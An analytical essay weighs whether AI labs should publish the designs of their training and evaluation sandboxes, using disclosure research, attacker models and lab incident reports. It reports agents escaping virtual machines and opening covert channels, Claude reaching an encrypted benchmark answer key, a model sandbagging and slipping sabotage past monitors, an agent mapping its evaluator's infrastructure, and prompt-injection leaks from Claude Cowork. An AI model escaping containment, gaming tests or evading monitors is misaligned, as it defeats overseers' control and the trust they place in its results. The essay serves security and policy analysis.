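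OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A convincing safety case for a dangerous training run would have to explain how the sandbox works, so the proposal could eventually require labs to document their sandboxes in much more detail, though not necessarily in public.

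### A public toolkit, and the documents compared

AISI has released more than either company, because it wants other organisations to run its sandboxes themselves. Its toolkit is public, including the source code and default settings. Google also developed gVisor and released its code, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since used gVisor to isolate their models.

| Publication | Sandboxes covered | Details given | Details missing | Stated purpose |
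|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Research clusters | Design, with product names | Permitted destinations, detection methods, test results | Help other labs and security professionals |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Three products | Design, source code of one sandbox, short incident reports | Internal test sandboxes, most of the claude.ai network | Share lessons that others may need |
| OpenAI, August 18, 2026 | Training and test environments | Security requirements, outline of monitoring | Sandbox software, settings, alarm thresholds | Be transparent about a changing approach |
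| OpenAI, October 23, 2026 | Training and test environments | Design, kinds of outside connection, summary of test findings | Settings, judging by the two press accounts | Describe how it secures these environments |
| OpenAI, November 18, 2026 | Research, staff use and public release | Outline of the layers, stopping time, rules for disclosing incidents | Settings, judging by the Japanese summary | Explain how it manages risk at each stage |
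| AISI toolkit | Sandboxes that anyone can run | Design, source code, default settings, some test tasks | Private test set | Let other organisations use it |

The companies describe specific flaws and how they fixed them. They publish the designs of the sandboxes on their own servers, sometimes naming components, but withhold the settings. Anthropic released source code only for a sandbox that already runs on customers' machines. Several proposals would have AI labs do about the same, publishing designs and withholding configurations. The labs seem to have settled on this practice without a common rule.

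The labs' stated reasons for publishing deserve some caution, because a company may also want to recruit engineers, win corporate customers or recover from an embarrassing breach. OpenAI's 2024 post shows that a lab will sometimes describe its internal security without being prompted by a scandal. But that post covered isolation much more briefly than the ones that followed the breach, and OpenAI might not have written those if its models had stayed inside their sandbox.

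### Why internal sandboxes are a different case

A product sandbox and an internal one can use the same components but face different dangers. Customers use a model that has its public safeguards, whereas models in development, as OpenAI points out, may not have completed their safety training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's November post gave further reasons for stricter controls during research. Research can involve much larger set-ups than any customer would use, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one.

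OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's alignment and on classifiers after release. A vulnerability in an internal sandbox matters more because there are fewer other safeguards if the sandbox fails. This strengthens the case for outside scrutiny, but also for secrecy, since the internal sandbox is usually closer to unreleased weights and to the rest of the lab's network.

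Before release, once a model passes certain tests, OpenAI's staff begin to use it outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Publishing the sandbox's complete design would still give outsiders no information about this stage.

### Does a sandbox need its outsiders' trust?

Simon Willison complains that, without detailed documentation, it is hard to know how far to trust sandboxing products. An accountant who wants Claude Cowork to tidy a folder of invoices first needs to know whether Claude can delete the files or see passwords stored on the computer, and where it could send what it reads. These questions can be answered for Cowork, which, for example, offers a mode in which Claude can edit files but not delete them, and keeps login details outside the virtual machine. Another vendor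 could call its product "sandboxed" even if it differed on every point. A customer who cannot find out these details must either keep anything valuable away from the product or take the vendor's word.

This customer also needs a way to check the documentation, because it might be wrong. When a product runs on their own computer, customers can test whether the sandbox blocks the network, or read the findings of somebody who has. Anthropic has released the code for Claude Code's sandbox, which makes such checks easier. For claude.ai, which runs on Anthropic's servers, customers have to rely much more on the description.

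Only OpenAI's own researchers have to decide whether to put files into its training sandbox, and they can consult internal documents, so the company could satisfy Willison's argument in its original form without publishing anything. The nearest outside equivalent to a user is a third-party evaluator that runs tests in a lab's environment and needs to know whether the results are sound. The lab can send that evaluator the documentation privately.

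But people who never use a sandbox can still be harmed when it fails. Hugging Face did not choose OpenAI's sandbox and could not have switched to a safer competitor. A customer at least accepts the risk in exchange for a useful product. On grounds of fairness, outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to reassurance than customers.

It is less clear that a published design would reassure outsiders. Hugging Face could hardly have reorganised its defences around a diagram of another company's containers. Outsiders also cannot test a private sandbox, so only the lab could check the description, which would leave out the settings that the sandbox's safety partly depends on. A credible report from someone independent who had examined the real system would help them more.

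Publishing a sandbox design can help hold a lab accountable even when nobody can test it. People can compare the lab's claims with what an incident later reveals, as they can now do with OpenAI's 2024 account of its network. Engineers at other labs can also notice that a layer is missing without having access to the machines. These benefits are weaker than the ones Willison wants for users, and they depend on competent people reading what the lab has published.

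## Does publication lead to flaws being found and fixed?

Publishing a sandbox design improves security only if someone outside the lab finds a real flaw and reports it, and the lab fixes it. Labs began describing their evaluation sandboxes too recently for anyone to know how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from AI products, open-source isolation software, operating systems and ciphers. It suggests that outsiders do find flaws that insiders miss, but those outsiders usually had something to run or attack, which a design document alone doesn't give them.

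### Who found Anthropic's flaws?

Anthropic's account of how it isolates Claude in its products lists four risks that the company had missed. Outsiders pointed out three of them, and Anthropic's own testers found the fourth, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers privately reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code through Anthropic's disclosure programme. The main weakness was that the program acted on files in a folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder, so a stranger's code could run on the user's computer. Anthropic fixed each case by making the program wait for the user's answer.

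A third party also showed that Claude Cowork could leak data. The egress filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs, but did not check whose account would receive the data. A user's files could therefore reach an attacker even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now checks that such traffic belongs to the user's own session. The third party was probably a security company, since PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a leak of this kind and appeared two days after the product's launch. Corporate customers pointed out the remaining risk, the loss of monitoring inside the virtual machine.

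Anthropic chose which risks to write about, so the fact that outsiders found three out of four doesn't show what share of flaws outsiders find in general. Claude Code and Cowork run on customers' computers, where anyone can test them and watch what happens. Anthropic published its detailed account of the designs in May 2026, after it had learned of all these problems. Some of the researchers may have read its documentation, but they could probably have found the same weaknesses by using the products.

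Outsiders can't examine an evaluation sandbox in this way because it never leaves the lab. Anthropic's record therefore supports letting outsiders test a sandbox more than publishing a description of one they can't test. The Cowork leak is a partial exception. If a design document had stated that the virtual machine could send files to Anthropic's service, a careful reader might, without running anything, have asked whose files and whose account.

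### Open code or long use?

Anthropic reported that the standard isolation software in its products held up while its custom egress proxy failed. The standard software included gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts the system calls a program can make). Both have public source code, so an advocate of openness could count this as a success.

But Cowork's virtual machines rely on mostly closed-source software from Apple and Microsoft, which Anthropic also found dependable. Long use explains the whole pattern better than openness does. Attackers had probed the standard software for years, whereas the proxy was new and only Anthropic's own engineers had much reason to examine it.

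Openness and long use are hard to separate completely. Companies may adopt a tool partly because they can inspect its code, and a widely adopted tool then attracts more testing. Apple and Microsoft can also afford large in-house security teams, which a small custom component inside an AI lab is unlikely to get. For such a component, outside review might substitute for the years of use it hasn't had.

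Anthropic's "dependable" also means only that nobody had seen the standard software fail in Anthropic's products. Five months later, OpenAI reported on a much harsher test.

### What OpenAI's agents found in public code

OpenAI's white-box tests in October 2026 used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026). Teams of agents tried to reach the internet from OpenAI's training environment, cross its internal boundaries and pass information between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

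The agents succeeded at all three. Some combined flaws in isolation software, including previously unknown ones, to escape lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host. Others found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave the environment limited internet access, such as authentication and logging. Agents also found unintended channels between isolated tasks, though most were slow and hard to use. OpenAI responded with software patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring.

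The flaws in isolation software suggest that making code public does not ensure it is safe. OpenAI worked on repairs with the maintainers of gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the project behind the container software Docker. Docker has been public since 2013 and gVisor since 2018. Large companies depend on them, so they have probably had more professional review than most free software, yet reviewers had missed these flaws. Some of the flaws may have been recent, because projects like these keep adding code. Judging how badly public review failed would require knowing the age of each flaw.

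Openness did help once OpenAI had found the flaws. OpenAI could send repairs to the maintainers, who could pass them on to all the software's users, including Anthropic. If each lab had written its own secret equivalent, OpenAI's work would have protected only OpenAI. The repairs to OpenAI's own services protect only OpenAI, and a lab that has made the same mistakes must learn about them from OpenAI's description.

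Even public fixes take time to reach users. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes fixes that developers had published but that had not yet reached users of a stable version of Linux.

The tests did not depend on publication. OpenAI can show its agents any private code, and it found the weaknesses in its own services without telling outsiders how those services worked. In Anderson's terms, this is the favorable case in which the owner's testers have the source and attackers do not. When many labs share software, openness helps because one lab's testing protects the others. Publishing a sandbox design that only one lab uses helps other labs in this way only if they copy it or recognise their own mistakes in it.

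### Does public code become safer with age?

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers prioritize security and publish their code together with a record of every change. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, used that record to find out whether the system had become more secure. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched earlier versions of the code by hand to find when each one was introduced.

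Of the flaws in the study, 87, or 62%, were already present in the first version examined. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But the decline was slow, and half of the reported original flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how the number of reports falls as developers remove flaws. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted the data acceptably. It has the form

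R(t) = R₀ / (1 + ct)

where R is the expected number of reports per day, R₀ is its value at the start, t is the time in years and c is a constant. R began at 0.051, or about one report every 20 days, and ended at 0.024, or about one every 42 days. Since the study lasted 7.5 years, c is about 0.15. After a long time this curve falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is what Anderson's model predicts. On the same curve, halving the rate again would take about another 14 years of similar effort. The model also implies that reviewers had found about two thirds of the original flaws, so around 40 were still waiting.

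This is good evidence that persistent work on public code makes it more secure, but the study had no closed system for comparison, so it is weak evidence that publication caused the improvement. OpenBSD's own developers did much of the searching, including a large audit before the study period. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they looked, and reports can fall because people lose interest.

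Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems it examined. Two of those three, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, were closed-source commercial products, and the third, FreeBSD 4.0, was open source. Ozment and Schechter argued that Rescorla's database did not reliably show when a flaw had first appeared, so they dated each flaw themselves.

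*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the more hopeful result. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. Both became less vulnerable, but today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code than their predecessors. If the same is true of sandboxes, a lab that keeps replacing its custom parts will keep introducing new flaws, and reviewers will have to start again on each new part.

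Public code can also go without serious review for years. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts a large part of the web's traffic, was in public code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. The scandal brought the project attention and money, and far more people were paid to read the code, which was already public. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month as before Heartbleed and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

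### Does disclosure hurry the repair?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors act faster once a flaw is public. They used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates flaw reports, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. As an invented example, if disclosure raised a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5%, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20.

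Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted figures for 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had released. This simple comparison of public and private reports seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. One possible explanation is that researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors repair dangerous flaws first. Private reports would then get faster repairs even if publicity sped up every repair. A statistical model can correct for severity, but only as well as the records describe it.

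Anthropic's handling of the data leak is an example of publicity working, though slowly, since it apparently took two rounds to get the weakness repaired. According to SecurityWeek, the security researcher Johann Rehberger privately reported a leak of this type on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report because it considered the leak a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published the findings, the company told Rehberger that such leaks did belong in its disclosure programme. Yet when Cowork came out in January 2026, PromptArmor still described the underlying weakness as known and unresolved. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that by January 16 Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was sending out updates.

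The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) followed this process. The organisation told OpenAI on February 24, 2026 about a weakness in the sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day. Nine weeks later the organisation published the advisory as a "0Day", its label for flaws the vendor has not yet fixed.

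These cases support publishing particular flaws if their owners are slow to act. They don't show that a lab has to publish its whole design, because Rehberger and the others found their flaws by using a product. An outsider who can't access a private sandbox will rarely have a flaw to report.

### HAWK, a design published so that people would attack it

A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method of proving who sent a message. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to withstand attack by future quantum computers. Researchers at Leiden University helped design it, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers submitted HAWK to a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, which publishes the candidates so that any cryptographer can try to break them before anyone relies on them.

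NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the signature schemes that survived an 18-month evaluation. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, NIST official Liu (2025) had asked outsiders to make more attempts to attack the schemes and find errors in their specifications.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the serious attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, after two years of expert review had missed it. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained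 impractical to break, but their keys would have had to double in size to provide the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users had to change anything.

This is close to an ideal result for openness, since an outsider found a flaw in a published design while the design was still easy to abandon. It reflects less well on the human reviewers, because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in Cryptography Engineering (2026). Somebody had applied the field's known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green's broader explanation is that too few people have studied the mathematical problems on which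 schemes like this depend.

Public review can also create misplaced confidence. HAWK's specification cited a published analysis to support its claim of additional security properties. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that the claim was false for HAWK as specified. Readers of the specification could reasonably have assumed that experts had settled the question.

A sandbox resembles HAWK in some ways, because a mistake in the design can defeat the whole system however carefully engineers implement it. But HAWK's specification contained everything an attacker needed, so anyone could program the scheme and test an attack on it. A sandbox design leaves out the configuration and usually the code. Cryptographers also build reputations by breaking candidate standards, and it isn't clear that anyone would build one by criticising a lab's sandbox design. The timing differs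 too, since a lab normally describes a sandbox that is already in use. A lab that wanted to imitate NIST would publish the design and wait for reviewers' comments before using it.

### Who would review a sandbox they cannot run?

An outside engineer who suspects a flaw in a published design cannot confirm it without access to the lab's private sandbox. The lab may have fixed the flaw with a setting that the published design leaves out, so the engineer could spend weeks on a problem that does not exist. Companies that depend on gVisor have a reason to look for its flaws, but hardly anyone outside a lab depends on that lab's sandbox. The manuals for the banks' PIN processors were online for years and few people read them, and a published sandbox design might get just as little attention.

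AI weakens this objection because anyone can, with little effort, ask a model what is wrong with a published design. The HAWK attack suggests that a model can make up for some of its user's lack of expertise. If a lab also published source code, outsiders could combine it with free components such as gVisor to build a working copy, then set agents to attack it.

However, the lab gets the same help, and usually more, because it can use unreleased models and show them its actual configuration. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expected models to "soon drive most security work". In Anderson's model, when secrecy makes flaws five times harder to find, publication helps only if outsiders add four hours of testing for each hour the lab has done. A lab that runs agents day and night raises the number of hours outsiders must add. If tokens are a fair measure of hours, outsiders would have to use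 about four times OpenAI's hundreds of billions of tokens. A university might find $100,000 for an important cipher, but few outsiders could afford that much testing of somebody else's sandbox.

Outsiders may still help because they look in different places, so an hour of their work may be more useful than an extra hour of the lab's. OpenAI seems to agree. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use its models alongside its staff to test its defences, and that it valued their "differentiated expertise". OpenAI gets this help by inviting people in, without publishing anything for them to read.

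Checking the results has also become harder than producing them. Besides the HAWK attack, Anthropic's model improved a known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. It found the improvement in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

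With a private sandbox, only the lab can make that check. Suppose a lab publishes its design and receives 500 plausible reports written with AI, of which five describe real flaws. At two hours each, checking them would take one engineer about six months. Models could do some of the sorting, but the lab might still start ignoring reports, as vendors have done before. It could avoid much of this work by releasing a version of its custom components that outsiders can run, with invented settings, and accepting only reports that include a working demonstration. The people reporting flaws would then do most of the checking, but attackers would also have a copy to practise on.

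## What could human attackers gain from a published design?

A published sandbox design would save an intruder some time, mostly in working out the layout, but it would not give them access. A configuration is more useful to an attacker, and an unfixed flaw is more useful still.

### Who would attack a sandbox, and why?

A thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model can run it without the lab's safeguards. The weights are usually kept on a server outside the sandbox, but that server exchanges messages with the sandbox throughout a test, so an attacker could use the sandbox to reach the weights or the rest of the lab's network. A saboteur might want to change a test result, for example to make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. An egress filter does little against sabotage, because nothing has to leave the sandbox.

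A description of how a sandbox connects to outside systems helps attackers get in, even though labs build these sandboxes mainly to contain a model. If a sandbox fetches software from a package server, for instance, anyone who can tamper with that server may be able to get their own code inside.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, ranks attackers in five classes: amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, crime syndicates and insiders, leading state agencies on routine operations, and the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation. The report identifies 38 methods of attack and estimates how feasible each is for each class, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Some methods exploit a zero-day or a flaw that already has a patch,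 and others use stolen login details, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains. A sandbox design can show an attacker which flaws and login details would be useful, though it contains neither.

A published design would probably help attackers in the middle of RAND's scale the most. An amateur with a perfect diagram still can't get through well-tested isolation software. A state agency can spend months mapping the network, or recruit an employee who already knows it. A criminal group with a limited budget is more likely to give up if it has to work out the design itself.

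Even a lab that publishes nothing may not keep its design secret for long. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same scale of attackers to the know-how behind AI progress, and identifies 44 methods of attack. Unlike weights, which are files a lab can lock away in one place, know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can reveal part of it in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A sandbox design can leak in similar ways, because its outline fits on a page and the engineers who maintain the sandbox have to know it. A lab that fears state agencies should therefore assume they can obtain the design.

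### How much time does a design save?

Suppose a criminal group needs 60 days to break into a lab's sandbox. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the group's gain depends on what the lab publishes.

| What the lab publishes | Days to map the sandbox | Days to find a usable flaw | Days to carry out the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| The design | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
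| The design and configuration | 1 | 15 | 5 | 21 |
| An unfixed flaw, with its location | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A published design spares attackers most of the work of mapping the sandbox and suggests where to concentrate their search for flaws. The configuration also gives software versions, so attackers can look up the known flaws in each one. If any of those flaws is still unfixed, they don't need to find a new one.

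Probing a network can set off alarms. In this example, publishing the design lets the attacker skip 20 days of probing, during which the lab's staff might have noticed the intruder.

### What happens after someone publishes a flaw?

Most research on disclosure concerns specific flaws, not designs. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws that finders announced publicly with those first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their post for LSE Business Review.

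Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more firms than attacks on the privately reported ones, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster and that attackers then moved on to other flaws, so they don't conclude that private reporting is better.

For a lab guarding unreleased weights, early attacks matter more than the total number. A thief needs to succeed only once, and patching the flaw a week later won't make the weights secret again. But if the software is the lab's own and private, the lab can fix a flaw before it is disclosed, which most of the firms in the study could not do.

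The study also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws. Attackers may choose times when defenders are overstretched. If so, 2026 has been a bad year for publishing flaws, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in The Record. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into attacks. They saw one group exploit a flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had done the same by the seventh day.

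Attackers can act on published information within a day or two. On November 8, 2026, the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, and set up decoy copies of the software to detect attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Working demonstrations also speed up attacks. According to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German technology site, the security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a public demonstration existed began within 48 hours of its release.

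Across all exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly report (Garrity, 2026), found that attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as before. The median may have fallen partly because so many of the flaws available to attackers were new.

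### More flaws than anyone can fix

By November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year in CVE, the main public catalogue. A separate count for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to look for flaws in important software, shows how far repairs have fallen behind. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, and the figures below are from November 2.

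| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported findings. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so some will turn out not to be flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published from one such batch.

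VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since early September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement. But even by Anthropic's figures, most reported flaws remained open.

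The supply of people limits how quickly flaws found by AI can be checked and repaired. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough staff to check what its models found. Maintainers then have to write, test and release each repair. AI has been less help with repairs than with searching, at least in the tests described in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely repaired a flaw completely, and often closed some of the vulnerable paths but missed others. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

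A longer queue gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw they know about before users install the repair. The queue doesn't give them a public list of targets, because Anthropic's ledger doesn't name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends. Before then, the ledger shows a cryptographic fingerprint that people can later check the details against. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger also shows the flaw's status, severity ratings and discovery date. Disclosure is harder when the deadline arrives before the repair. According to Garrity, more than 150 findings had passed their deadlines by July and Anthropic had still not published them.

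In response to its own queue, the curl project has since October 26 taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help. It still takes reports of serious flaws through a private channel. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below the serious level.

### Why the 1.4% figure is only partly reassuring

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026 by mid-November, or about 1.4% of the year's total. The share was the same in the first half of the year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or about 1.3%.

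If attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of published flaws, they still exploit more flaws. The ratio also compares flaws newly known to be exploited with flaws newly published. These groups only partly overlap because attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so a sudden rise in published flaws lowers the ratio before attackers have had time to try the new ones.

The average is also a poor guide for an AI lab. A third of the flaws exploited in early 2026 were in software for managing websites, where an attacker can hit thousands of victims with one tool. Someone who wants a particular lab's weights will look for any flaw that works there, even one that other attackers rarely use. If nobody detects the theft, it may never enter the statistics.

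### One weakness, several labs

Labs build their sandboxes partly from the same public software, so a weakness in one component can expose several labs' sandboxes. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that it said underpin much of the internet "and much of our own infrastructure". Its ledger of flaws includes a high-severity one in Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which starts containers.

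Suppose three labs publish designs that name the same isolation software. One lab finds a serious flaw in it, repairs its own copy in a day and describes the problem in an incident report. The second lab takes a week to install the repair, and the third takes three weeks. In the meantime, anyone who has read the designs knows which labs to attack. The first lab could prevent this by warning the other labs and the software's maintainers before it publishes the report.

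A lab can also leave out product names and write only that it uses "a lightweight virtual machine". This helps a little, but so few labs train the most powerful models that an attacker could try each lab. Labs are exposed in the same way if several of them test models in one contractor's environment. Irregular, the company that summarised the RAND report, was involved in several of the 2026 incidents.

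Publication may also make sandboxes more alike, because other labs can copy a design that looks good. AISI's reference architecture is meant to be copied, and it should help labs with less experience. But a mistake in the architecture could reappear in every copy. Maintainers can, however, repair a shared component for everyone at once, as they did with the flaws OpenAI reported in October.

### Could a capable attacker do without the design?

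Advocates of publication can reply that secrecy no longer delays attackers much, because attackers have AI too. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws in software, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. An attacker can use such a model to search the public code of common isolation software for flaws without knowing anything about a particular lab. Job advertisements, conference talks and the fixes a lab contributes to open-source projects may reveal much of the rest of its design.

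There is some evidence that different people now find the same flaws independently. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others were finding and fixing the flaws first. But the size of the jump is hard to interpret because Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

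This reply is strong for shared software, which anyone can download and study. It is weaker for the parts a lab wrote itself, since an attacker has no copy to analyze with a model. AI makes it easier to probe the real system, but the lab may still notice the probes. A lab therefore gives away little by announcing that it runs containers inside virtual machines, and more by publishing the code of the proxy that connects them to the outside, particularly if nobody has tested that code thoroughly.

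## What could the model under test gain from a published design?

An evaluation sandbox differs from most secured systems because the possible adversary, the model under test, is already inside and can study its surroundings for as long as the test lasts. A published design would therefore tell the model little new about those surroundings. It would help the model most with the parts it can't see from where its commands run, such as how many outer layers there are and where the monitoring is.

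Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up the design during a test, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

### From a web page to behaviour in a test

A published design changes a model's behaviour only if the design enters the training data, the model retains it, and the model then recognises the sandbox and acts on that information. There is less evidence for each successive step.

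Developers collect training text from the web in bulk. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes how public test questions end up in training data this way, and a lab's security post could too. But a model whose training data ends in September can't have learned a design posted in October.

Models can also learn from documents how a model under test is supposed to behave. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) generated 164,470 documents about an invented company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, on these documents, then trained it to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the finished model added the symbol to 91% of its answers without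 being prompted to, while the original model almost never used it. But in tasks where the model acts as an agent, the symbol appeared in about 1% of answers at most, and in no more than 6.3% even when the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation.

A real design would affect a model much less than 164,470 documents on one subject. The second round of training also reinforced the use of the symbol, so the documents don't account for the whole effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. That result concerns a model's general tendencies, not whether it would remember how a particular lab arranges its firewalls.

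Some evidence suggests that models connect what they know with what they see in a test. Anthropic has seen Claude work out, unprompted, which benchmark it was taking and use that knowledge to access the encrypted answer key.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that knowing a sandbox's design helps a model escape. None of these studies compared models that had read about their sandbox with models that had not. In its October white-box tests, OpenAI gave its agents source code and documents to look for flaws, but did not measure how much that material helped them. A lab could measure this by running the same escape tests twice, once with the design in the model's instructions and once without it.

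A model might gain more from details of the monitoring than from the sandbox's layout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. A model with that ability could use a list of what the monitors look for to avoid detection.

### What an agent worked out for itself

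In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI tested how much an agent can discover without being given the design. Staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and told it to find out all it could about how and why they had deployed it. Outside the sandbox, it could at first reach only the internal services that connected it to language models.

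The agent identified AISI by name, the cloud provider and the hardware, and inferred the full name of the employee running the test. It worked out how AISI routes and authenticates requests to its models, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

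This suggests that a model can discover a secret design by investigating its sandbox thoroughly. That would probably happen more slowly in an ordinary test, where nobody tells the agent to investigate. Much of what the agent used in the experiment was configuration, such as names and identifiers left in settings, which labs would not publish anyway. The agent also mapped only part of AISI's cloud infrastructure.

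How long secrecy lasts therefore depends on the layer. A published description of the container would help a capable agent little, because the agent can inspect the container from within. A description of an outer firewall or a monitor would help more, because the agent can otherwise learn about those mainly by probing.

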